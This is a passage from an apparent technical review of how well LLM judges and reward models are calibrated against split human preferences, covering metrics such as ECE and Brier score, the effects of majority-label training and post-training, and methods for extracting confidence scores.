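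For any pair, the expected Brier score against a randomly drawn vote is (q − p*(x))² + p*(x)(1 − p*(x)). The second term depends only on how people's votes split, so it is the same for every judge. When two judges score the same pairs, the difference between their Brier scores therefore estimates the difference between their squared distances from p*(x), even if each pair has only one vote. One judge's score is harder to interpret on its own, because a score of 0.21 could come from a perfect judge on pairs that split 70 to 30, or from an imperfect judge on pairs where people mostly agree.

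### A calibrated judge that knows nothing

Scoring against single votes also partly fixes the problem with ECE. On pairs that split 70 to 30, a judge that states 0.7 will agree with 70% of the votes, so its ECE is 0. But a judge can also get an ECE of about 0 without reading either response. If developers randomise which response they label A, about half of all votes will go to B, so a judge can get this score by stating 0.5 on every pair.

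Suppose annotators split 90 to 10 on every pair, and the more popular response is equally likely to be A or B. A judge that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of 0, even though it is off by 0.4 on every pair. A judge that outputs the true split also has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the first judge.

The two judges pass the same calibration test because calibration only compares averages over all cases with the same forecast. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) distinguishes strong calibration from weak calibration with a weather example. On some days a forecaster gives sun, rain and snow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and on others 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It rains on 20% of the first set of days and 40% of the second. If the two sets are equally large, it rains on 30% of all the days with a 0.3 forecast of rain, so the rain forecasts are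 weakly calibrated. The forecaster is not strongly calibrated, because that requires the frequencies to match the forecast within each set of days with the same three probabilities.

With two responses and no ties, the probability of B determines the probability of A, so weak and strong calibration are the same. The judge that always states 0.5 satisfies both. Baan and colleagues' requirement is stricter because the forecast must match the human split on each pair. Thies and colleagues found that reward models' calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark, so neither measure can replace the other.

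### How few annotators inflate the distance

Most preference datasets have far fewer than 100 votes per pair. Vote shares based on only a few votes are noisy, so even a judge whose confidence equals p*(x) exactly will appear to differ from them. The table gives the average absolute difference for such a judge.

| Annotators per pair | Population splits 50 to 50 | 70 to 30 | 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
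| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

RoBERTa's distance of 0.22 on ChaosNLI is a poor result because 100 people labelled each item, but a perfect judge could get a similar distance on pairs with three votes each. We therefore can't compare distances between datasets with different numbers of annotators. A distance measured on a dataset such as MultiPref, which has four votes per pair, means little without a baseline like the one in the table.

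Baan and colleagues built a baseline for ChaosNLI from the human votes. Twice, they drew 20 of each item's 100 votes, used the shares among those 20 as predictions, and measured their distance from the shares among all 100. The two sets of predictions had almost identical error distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between these distributions was 0.004, where 0 means they are the same. The divergence from the first set's errors to RoBERTa's was 0.688, or 0.611 after temperature scaling. RoBERTa's errors are therefore far larger than the noise from using 20 votes.

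With m independent votes per pair, noise adds p*(x)(1 − p*(x))/m to the expected squared distance. We can correct for this by subtracting s(1 − s)/(m − 1), an unbiased estimate of that amount, where s is the observed share of votes for B. The correction needs at least two votes per pair, and the corrected distance is only meaningful as an average over many pairs.

### Choosing between judges

Which of two judges scores better can depend on whether the target is the majority preference or the share of people who hold it. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A on every pair, and that one judge puts this share at 0.95 and another at 0.45. The first judge scores better against the majority preference because it always favours A, but the second scores better against the share because its estimate is off by 0.15 rather than 0.35.

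*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such choices matter in practice when a rater considers more than one answer reasonable but the instructions allow only one. It proposes asking raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable.

Forced choices can make people and a judge disagree even when they rate the responses the same way. Suppose 40% of people find only A acceptable, 20% find only B acceptable, and 40% find both acceptable. If everyone in the last group picks A when forced to choose, the vote is 80 to 20 for A. Now suppose a judge, run many times, gives the same ratings in the same proportions but picks B whenever it rates both acceptable. It will pick B in 60% of runs and disagree with the human majority.

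Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge selected using forced-choice validation could perform up to 31% worse than one selected using response sets. That is the largest difference they found, so the usual difference is presumably smaller.

An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), includes a case in which the distribution may be the worse target. Five judges rated online comments for toxicity, in a dataset whose available labels merge "not toxic" with "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how many of the people behind the merged label would also have accepted "toxic" as an answer. If none would, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge with the best match to the majority, agreed with people's decisions to allow or block a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral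 Small, which had the lowest squared error, agreed 6% of the time. If 30% would, Mistral Small agreed 84% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%. The decision to block a comment depends on which side of a threshold the human share falls, and a judge can be close to that share on average but still fall on the wrong side.

The same version also simulated judges and raters. In the simulations, using three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement metric did.

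### Separating clear cases from contested ones

A single average over a dataset can also make a judge look as good as people when it is not. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. On MNLI, another natural language inference dataset with five votes per item, they compared agreement among people with agreement between the human majority and the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

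| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between majority and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At most three of five agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model gave a different answer from the annotators on 11% of the items where all five agreed. On average it still seems to agree with the majority slightly more than people agree with each other, but this apparent advantage comes from items where the annotators did not all agree. Even random answers can have this advantage, because when two people disagree about a question with two possible answers, a coin toss always matches one of them.

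The comparison on unanimous items is unfair to the model, though. Selecting items on which five people agreed guarantees perfect human agreement, but a sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. A fairer test would sort the items by four people's votes and compare the model with the fifth person.

Elangovan and colleagues report the same pattern for preferences in MT-Bench, but from very small samples. For one pair of models, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 matched the majority on 8 of the 14 comparisons where people were unanimous and on 16 of the 21 where 60% to 80% of them agreed. Its raw rate of agreement was higher where people disagreed, contrary to what we would expect, but with so few comparisons this may be chance.

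They also propose a measure for datasets with too few votes to estimate a distribution for each item. It groups items by their majority label, pools the human votes in each group, and compares them with the judge's pooled votes using Jensen-Shannon divergence (which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical). Pooling makes the estimate steadier but hides errors on individual pairs. If half of the pairs with a majority for A are unanimous and the other half split 60 to 40, the pooled human vote is 80 to 20. A judge that votes 80 to 20 on all of these pairs gets a perfect score without distinguishing the clear pairs from the contested ones.

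### When the majority is the right target

Baan and colleagues' title goes further than their argument. The oracle fails because its probabilities are vote shares, while ECE is computed as if they were the chance of matching the majority. For some purposes, we need the chance of matching the majority. If a developer must choose one response to show to everybody, the relevant risk is choosing the one most people like less. Someone who wants to know how many of a judge's verdicts a human panel would overturn also needs this probability, and should specify the size of the panel. When a question has a correct answer and annotators differ only because some of them made mistakes, the share who did matters little.

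Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) study the last case in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error, so disagreement among annotators can't justify overconfidence. When asked to state its confidence, GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs and had an ECE of 0.39.

They also introduce the TH-Score, which considers only verdicts with extreme confidence. By default, these are verdicts with confidence within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%. The score is:

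TH-Score = (exp(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage

Here accuracy is the share of extreme verdicts that are right, and percentage is the share of all verdicts that are extreme. If more than half of the extreme verdicts are right, the score is positive and grows as the judge makes more extreme verdicts. For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts were extreme and 83.5% of those were right, so the formula gives 15.1. Tian and colleagues report 7.55, and most of their other values are also about half what the formula gives.

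The TH-Score is meant to find judges whose confident verdicts developers can accept without checking, and accuracy and coverage among those verdicts are both relevant to that aim. But it has a serious flaw as a measure of calibration, because it can reward overconfidence. A judge that is right 60% of the time scores 10.5 if it reports 95% confidence on every pair, but 0 if it reports 60%, because none of its verdicts then count as extreme. On contested pairs where 70% of annotators agree, a judge that always matches the majority scores 0 if it reports 70% confidence and 64.9 if it reports 95%.

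## Why models give confident verdicts on contested pairs

A judge that predicts people's preferences well should be less confident about the gold and silver necklaces than about a pair where one response is clearly worse. Many reward models and judges are about equally confident in both cases. Several features of training and prompting could explain this, although much of the evidence comes from factual questions and may not carry over to preferences.

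### Confidence at different levels of agreement

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested each model on 500 withheld pairs, sorted by the annotators' votes. In high-agreement pairs, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. In agreed ties, most annotators called the responses equal. In diverging pairs, annotators preferred different responses.

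They also tested a language-model judge with the prompt from Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, and counted how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Type of pair | Reward model's confidence, MultiPref | Reward model's confidence, HelpSteer2 | Judge picks a winner, MultiPref | Judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.79 | 0.75 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
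| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.72 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.67 | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The reward models in the table are Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels. Their confidence is the average probability they assign to the response they score higher.

On MultiPref, the reward model's confidence wasn't especially high overall, but it didn't fall when annotators disagreed. It averaged 0.80 on diverging pairs and 0.79 on high-agreement pairs. No response can win more than three of the four votes on a diverging pair, so 0.80 is higher than any response's share of the votes. Some of these pairs would split less evenly in the whole population, because one unusual or careless annotator is enough to make a pair diverge. But that doesn't explain why confidence was no lower than on the high-agreement pairs, where 0.79 looks low if anything.

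Models are less confident when most people call two responses equal. Such responses are often similar texts, and a reward model tends to give similar texts similar scores. Responses that people disagree about are often very different, for example because one is seven times as long as the other or is a refusal. The gap between two scores may therefore reflect how different the responses are more than how much people agree about them.

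The judge's results on HelpSteer2 fit this explanation. It picked a winner less often on diverging pairs than on high-agreement ones. But on the pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, it picked a winner 65.0% of the time, about as often as on high-agreement pairs. If these pairs make up the same share of the test set as of the whole dataset, the judge picked a winner on only about 44% of the milder disagreements. It therefore declared more ties where annotators' preferences were weak, but not where they clashed. On MultiPref, it picked a winner on 76.0% of the strongly diverging pairs, the highest rate of all. These differences are uncertain, because a test set of 500 HelpSteer2 pairs would include about 120 diverging ones, so a gap of seven points could be chance.

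Other reward models showed a broadly similar pattern. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a much larger Bradley-Terry model, had an average confidence of 0.84 on MultiPref's high-agreement pairs and still 0.76 on its agreed ties. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5 did somewhat better. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on high-agreement pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties, but it rose again to 1.34 on strongly diverging pairs.

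Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when preferences are likely to diverge, but this is debatable. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge asked which response most people prefer should answer "A" rather than declare a tie. The judge test also measures only how often the judge picks a winner, not how confident it is. It does show that the verdicts alone reveal very little about which pairs divide people.

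### Which side the judge takes

Zhang and colleagues found that a judge favours certain kinds of response on contested pairs, so its choices don't cancel out over a benchmark the way random ones largely would. In diverging MultiPref pairs based on potentially harmful prompts, when one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4% of the time, with ties on the rest. When both responses were refusals but only one encouraged the user to seek professional help, that one won 76.7% of the time. Refusals that flatly stated that the model could not comply lost 70.7% of the time to refusals that didn't.

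They found similar results on WildBench, another automated benchmark. Of the 50 prompts that a trained model ranked as most divisive, 21 led some language models to comply and others to refuse. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six other cases, one model asked the user to clarify an underspecified prompt and lost in five of them.

Annotators may also have preferred compliance, so the judge's consistent preference for it is not necessarily a bias relative to people. Checking this would require comparing the judge's 68.4% with the share of annotators who preferred the complying response to the same prompts. But even if 60% of people preferred compliance and the judge always chose the complying response, a developer whose model consistently refused such requests would lose every comparison, even though 40% of people preferred refusal.

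### Questions without a consensus

A model that answers a contested question neutrally may still favour one side when it judges other answers. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers for *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, such as whether parallel universes exist and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where the source dataset recorded human votes, they generally kept a question only if no answer had more than 70% of the votes.

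Radharapu and colleagues gave the questions to five models released between 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. When answering directly, a model could take a side or call the question debatable. When judging, it read two answers of up to 100 words, one for each side, which another copy of the same model had written. It could pick the better one or declare a tie. They ran each comparison three times and varied the order of the answers to offset position bias.

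All five models were less neutral when judging pairs of answers than when answering directly. When they instead scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, the results depended on the type of question. On controversial topics and matters of taste, models gave the two sides identical scores less often than they had called the question debatable. The reverse was true for questions about which of two explanations better fits a short story.

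This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it first appears, because a judge can rate one essay about parallel universes as better argued without taking a view on whether parallel universes exist. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position taken. They also had no human ratings of the essay pairs, so they could not rule out that people would have agreed on which essay was better.

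For some of the questions, they compared the judges' choices with the human votes on those questions, and found that the more decisive judges were further from the human split. But they had picked these questions because people were fairly evenly split on them. A decisive judge will be far from an even split whatever makes it decisive, so the result is weak evidence about whether judges become less decisive when people disagree.

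### Pairs with a correct answer

Tian and colleagues measured the overconfidence of 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. The results show how these models state confidence when they compare two responses, though they concern mistakes rather than contested preferences. The last column of the table adds accuracy and ECE. A judge's average confidence can't exceed this sum, and equals it if the judge is overconfident at every level of confidence.

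| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.12 | 89% |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.47 | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 95% |

For 13 of the 14 models, the sum is between 82% and 95%, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 70%. Most of these judges therefore seem to give around 90% confidence however often they are right, and the more accurate ones are better calibrated mainly because they make fewer mistakes. If a judge gives about 90% by default, we should expect it to do so on contested pairs too.

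Random guessing would pick the correct response half the time, so an accuracy as low as 20% suggests that the scoring also counts other outcomes as errors, perhaps ties or verdicts that change with the order of the responses. That would overstate the weaker judges' ECE.

### How majority labels sharpen the target

Training on majority labels teaches a model to be more confident than people's preferences justify. If 70% of a population prefers A, the majority label from five annotators will be A 84% of the time. A reward model that learns the labels perfectly will give A a probability of 0.84, and its score gap will be 1.64 instead of the 0.85 that matches the population.

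With five annotators, the score gap also roughly doubles at splits of 60 to 40 and 90 to 10. Adding annotators makes the problem worse, because a larger panel's vote is more likely to match the majority view. With 25 annotators, a 70 to 30 split in favour of A gives a 98% chance that the label is A.

Zhang and colleagues tested training on every annotator's vote separately instead. On MultiPref, this reduced the reward model's average confidence from 0.79 to 0.67 on high-agreement pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. Its accuracy in predicting individual votes barely changed, from 66% to 65%, so its average confidence was much closer to its accuracy. The effect was smaller on HelpSteer2, where confidence on high-agreement pairs fell from 0.75 to 0.72.

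However, models trained on all votes still favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on high-agreement ones. This makes sense, because majority voting can explain why confidence is too high, but not why it is just as high on contested pairs. It inflates the training targets without changing their order. A 60 to 40 split still has a lower target than a 70 to 30 split, so a model that learned the inflated targets perfectly would still be less confident on the more contested pair.

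### Score gaps that keep growing

Bradley-Terry training can also inflate confidence when each pair has only one label. Suppose ten people vote on a pair, seven for A and three for B, and a model trains on all ten votes. The average penalty is lowest when the score gap is 0.85, which corresponds to a 0.70 probability that A is preferred. Widening the gap to 3 raises the average penalty from 0.61 to 0.95, because the penalty on each of the three votes for B grows sharply.

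Now suppose the model sees only a single label, A. The penalty is 0.36 at a gap of 0.85, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling without reaching a minimum. A model flexible enough to learn each training pair individually can therefore always reduce its penalty by becoming more confident. The pair's own label does nothing to limit its confidence, though similar pairs with the opposite label do, as does stopping the training early.

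The experiment with all votes doesn't show how much this matters. It replaced majority labels with individual votes, but it also gave the model several labels per pair instead of one, and either change could have caused the fall in confidence.

Even with perfect data, a reward model would misjudge how people split on some pairs, because it has only one score for each response. Suppose a recipe has three versions: a plain one, the plain one with a useful tip added, and one in verse. 70% of people prefer the version with the tip to the plain one. Half of people love verse and half hate it, so they split evenly between the verse and the plain version. They also split almost evenly between the verse and the version with the tip, because one tip won't change the mind of someone with strong feelings about verse.

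A reward model that learns from the first two comparisons will give the plain and verse recipes the same score, and the version with the tip a score 0.85 higher. It will then predict that 70% of people prefer the tip to the verse, when the true share is about half. Its scores can't distinguish the divisive verse from the merely average plain recipe. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) makes the related argument that a record of which response each annotator chose doesn't capture the overall preferences of users who disagree. It distinguishes prompts that allow several correct answers from pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart. An annotator who has to choose a winner produces the same kind of label in both cases.

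### Preference collapse

Developers use reward models to train language models, and this step can turn a modest majority into near certainty. The standard method rewards the language model for high-scoring responses but penalises it for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the odds of writing A instead of B are:

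odds of A = (odds under the reference model) × exp((rA − rB) / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either response, and the reward model has correctly learned a 70 to 30 split in favour of A, which is a reward gap of 0.85. If β is 1, the trained model will write A 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, a common value, training raises the 7 to 3 odds to the tenth power, so the model will write A about 4,800 times for each time it writes B.

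*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term preference collapse for cases where a model's relative probability of writing the preferred response is greater than the share of people who prefer it. The formula shows that this can happen even when the reward model has no error.

Preference collapse describes what a model writes, though, not how it judges. If each user gets only one response, always writing the one that 70% of people prefer is a reasonable policy. A model could follow that policy and still predict, when asked, that 30% of people prefer the other response. Preference collapse can explain overconfident judges only if the one-sidedness in a model's writing carries over to its choices between responses.

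### Calibration after post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant, and it usually includes learning from human preferences. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and poorly calibrated after it. Xiao and colleagues found the same in several open models, which they tested on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. They suggest that a model that has learned from preference data to put nearly all of its probability on one of two responses also puts nearly all of it on one of four options, whether or not that option is correct.

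They then trained the models further on questions and correct answers from the relevant field, and ECE fell from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07. This shows that developers can fix the miscalibration, but it isn't strong evidence about the cause, because training on correct answers would probably also help a model that was overconfident for some other reason.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures the effect of post-training separately from that of the chat format that usually comes with it. It tests six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models before and after post-training, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after post-training, although accuracy also rose by 3.7 percentage points. Putting the questions in the chat format raised ECE further,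 to 0.22. The increase varied widely between models. The larger Llama model and the smallest Gemma model had nearly the same ECE before post-training, but afterwards, in the chat format, the Llama model's was 0.11 and the Gemma model's was 0.42. Because the comparison treats post-training as a whole, it can't show how much of the increase in ECE came from learning human preferences.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier message or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. The experiment included wrong options that the model might never have chosen, so the apparent source was enough to raise confidence.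 A judge that gives a verdict and then rates its confidence is also rating its own answer, but the researchers tested factual answers, not verdicts about preferences.

Leng and colleagues (2025) propose that preference training can also cause overconfidence because reward models often give higher scores to confident-sounding responses, whether or not they are correct.

Training with a bad incentive doesn't always have a large effect on calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for using confident language. Despite the paper's title, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The training was short, and the model often resisted the wrong answers at the start, so the result doesn't rule out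 larger effects from longer training.

All of these experiments used questions with correct answers. They show that post-training often makes a model put too much probability on one answer letter. A judge that must reply "A" or "B" also picks an answer letter, so it is plausible that the same training makes judges overconfident about preferences. Researchers could test this directly by giving contested pairs to the same model before and after post-training and comparing its probabilities with the human split each time.

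### Prompts that ask for a winner

A judge that can reply only "A" or "B" cannot show that it found the choice close. Outside judging, GPT-4o also often chose one of the two sides when Radharapu and colleagues asked it their questions without mentioning a neutral answer. Models were more likely to remain neutral when the prompt offered that option, so the researchers included it in all their main experiments.

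Allowing ties does not stop judges from picking winners, though. Their pairwise judges could declare a tie and still usually took sides more often than the same models did when answering. The Arena-Hard judge also picked a winner on 42.6% of the MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie. This may be because typical judging prompts list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth as criteria. Two responses of any substantial length will almost always differ on at least one of these, which gives the judge a reason to pick a winner. In a side experiment, GPT-4o compared one-word answers such as "yes" and "no" instead of short essays. It gave both answers very low scores and was extremely neutral, presumably because there was almost nothing to compare.

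The wording of the question may matter more than the answer options. A judge asked "Which response is better?" is correct to answer "A" even if only 55% of annotators prefer A, because it wasn't asked how many people would agree. If the judge has some information about the split, asking it for the percentage who would prefer A might reveal it.

On factual pairs, however, measuring confidence differently doesn't remove the overconfidence. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ECE on JudgeBench was 0.39 when it stated its confidence, 0.47 when they used its agreement with itself over ten runs, and 0.45 when they used the probability of the answer letter. If the model had doubts that the prompt merely kept it from stating, the last two methods should have detected more of them.

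### Evidence that models do respond to disagreement

Some newer results suggest that models and people find the same cases difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The researchers, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classified the texts. Everyone followed the same written instructions, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

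The models disagreed with each other most on the texts that also divided the researchers. Apart from one older and weaker model, they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement improved both among people and between people and models. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the texts or instructions, which affected both people and models.

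This is compatible with the results on MultiPref, where the reward model's confidence didn't fall on diverging pairs, because disagreement between models is different from doubt within one model. If seven out of ten models choose A and three choose B, each with 99% confidence, the split vote is a sign that the case is difficult, even though no single model's confidence gives any sign of it. The models are also newer than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, so a current judge might do better than the 2024 results suggest.

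The finding also may not extend to preferences. Nakamura and colleagues asked whether a text fits a defined category, and people who disagree about that usually disagree about how to read the text or the definition. Underspecified prompts cause similar disagreements about preferences, but they affect only about a fifth of diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Differences of taste, such as over length and format, are more common. The sorting of texts into clear and divisive ones is also rough, because it relied on only three researchers.

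The human study by Cao and colleagues gives some support for the same pattern in preferences. People often disagreed about the pairs that divided language models but agreed about the two control pairs. Two controls are far too few to estimate how closely the disagreements match. The study also began with pairs that divided models, so it can't be used to estimate how many pairs divide people but not models. For example, if most models have learned to prefer detailed answers, they may all choose the long response about the necklaces even if people are evenly split.

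## Ways to obtain a confidence score from a judge

When a judge compares the two answers about necklaces, it might give the letter A a probability of 0.97, give its confidence as 85%, and still choose B in three of ten repeated runs. Any of these figures could serve as its confidence score, but they measure different things, so a developer looking for contested pairs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they use.

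### The probability of the verdict token

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If a judge must answer "A" or "B", we can read the probabilities of these two tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. If A has 0.72, B has 0.08 and other tokens share the rest, the rescaled probability of A is 0.90. The more probable letter is the verdict, and its rescaled probability is the confidence. This takes one run and almost no computation beyond the verdict itself, but it needs access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

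*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this score against the majority human label, leaving out ties. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to chat assistants, GPT-4-turbo matched the majority on 72.4% of pairs and had an ECE of 0.217. Its AUROC was 0.642, so lower confidence was some indication that a verdict was wrong. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, had an ECE of 0.374 and an AUROC of 0.457, so it tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong.

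Position bias is one source of this false confidence. Suppose a judge sees little difference between two responses but gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever comes first, so that it looks almost certain in a single run. Shuffling the order of responses across a dataset keeps the bias from favouring one model, but it doesn't make the judge less confident on any pair. A judge that did this on every pair would be right half the time with confidence 0.95, for an ECE of 0.45.

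Token probability also becomes less informative when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. If the reasoning ends with "so A is the better answer", the next letter is nearly certain, even if the probabilities of A and B were close at the start. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this effect in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) by asking GPT-4o to choose between pairs of responses from MT-Bench. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of its verdict distribution was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. Reasoning raised its accuracy slightly, from 85.9% to 87.3%, but also raised its mean squared error from 0.101 to 0.136.

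*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that always reason before giving a verdict. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, the AUROC of token probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 across seven judges and was close to 0.5 for most.

### Confidence stated in words

The simplest alternative is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model that returns text and uses only a few extra tokens. However, the judge is usually asked how likely its verdict is to be correct, which is ambiguous when people disagree about a pair. It could mean either the share of people who agree with the verdict or the chance that the verdict matches the majority's.

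In the AlpacaEval test, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.215, almost the same as its token probability had. But the stated confidence was worse than the token probability at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.550.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, found a larger gap between calibration and AUROC. They tested four open models from 2024 on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, using 2,000 pairs from each and again leaving out ties. A verdict counted as right if it matched the response that people preferred. These are the results for MT-Bench:

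| Judge | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.658 | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.234 | 0.114 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.706 | 0.457 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.741 | 0.484 |

Stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability for all four judges but useless for finding their mistakes. It had a lower ECE in ten of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, but its AUROC was never above 0.502 in any of them. We would expect this pattern from a judge that states roughly the same confidence on every pair, like the flat judge in the invented example. A developer who chose between the two methods by ECE alone would usually pick stated confidence, which doesn't help identify which verdicts to recheck.

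Stated confidence does better in some other tests. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.69 for the stated confidence of Qwen 32B, compared with 0.51 for its token probability. Their prompt told the judge to express any doubts while reasoning, which may have helped. But for Llama 8B, stated confidence again did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.47. The two studies used different models, prompts and data, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

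### The vote share over sampled answers

Another method, called self-consistency, runs the same judge several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The confidence is the share of runs that reach the most common verdict. This method also needs only the judge's text output, but ten runs use about ten times as much compute as one.

The extra runs are worthwhile mainly when the judge reasons before answering. Suppose its reasoning favours A in seven runs out of ten, and in every run it gives its chosen letter a token probability of 0.99. The vote share for A is only 0.70, because it also reflects the variation between different lines of reasoning. If the judge answers with a single letter and no reasoning, repeated sampling takes more computation only to estimate the token probability, which is available from a single run.

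With few runs, the vote share is also biased upwards. A judge that chooses at random each time will still produce a majority, with an average vote share of 0.69 for five runs and 0.62 for ten.

Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 runs and found that ten gave the best calibration for most judges. On human preferences from the PPE benchmark, the resulting ECE was 0.065 for Qwen 32B and 0.223 for Llama 70B. On JudgeBench, Llama models were overconfident by this measure and Qwen models were underconfident. A correction that works for one family of models could therefore worsen the calibration of another.

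A high vote share shows that the judge is consistent, but it isn't evidence that people agree with it, because repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge always prefers long answers, it may choose the 356-word answer about necklaces in all ten runs even if people are evenly split. Repeated runs also can't reveal position bias if the responses stay in the same order.

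More elaborate comparisons of the sampled reasoning don't necessarily help. Jung and colleagues had Mistral-7B write 20 lines of reasoning for each pair, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the samples spread over the groups. This score, called semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.572 on AlpacaEval, which was better than the 0.457 of plain token probability but still poor given the computation needed to generate 20 samples per pair.

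### The full distribution over scores

A judge can also rate each response separately, for example from 1 to 9. Normally we keep only the most probable score, but the model assigns a probability to all nine scores. Suppose response A gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, while response B gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most probable score is 7 for both, so comparing those scores gives a tie. The mean scores are 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B, which favours A.

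We can turn the two distributions into a confidence by imagining that we draw one score for each response. A scores higher 64% of the time, and the scores are equal 36% of the time. If ties count half, the confidence in A is 0.82. Wang and colleagues tested this measure and several others, including one based on the difference between the means. All of these measures need the token probabilities and one run per response.

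The mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 out of 120 comparisons, mostly because it could separate responses whose most probable scores tied. When Llama-3.1-8B rated responses without reasoning, the most probable scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, comparing the means picked the better response 69% of the time.

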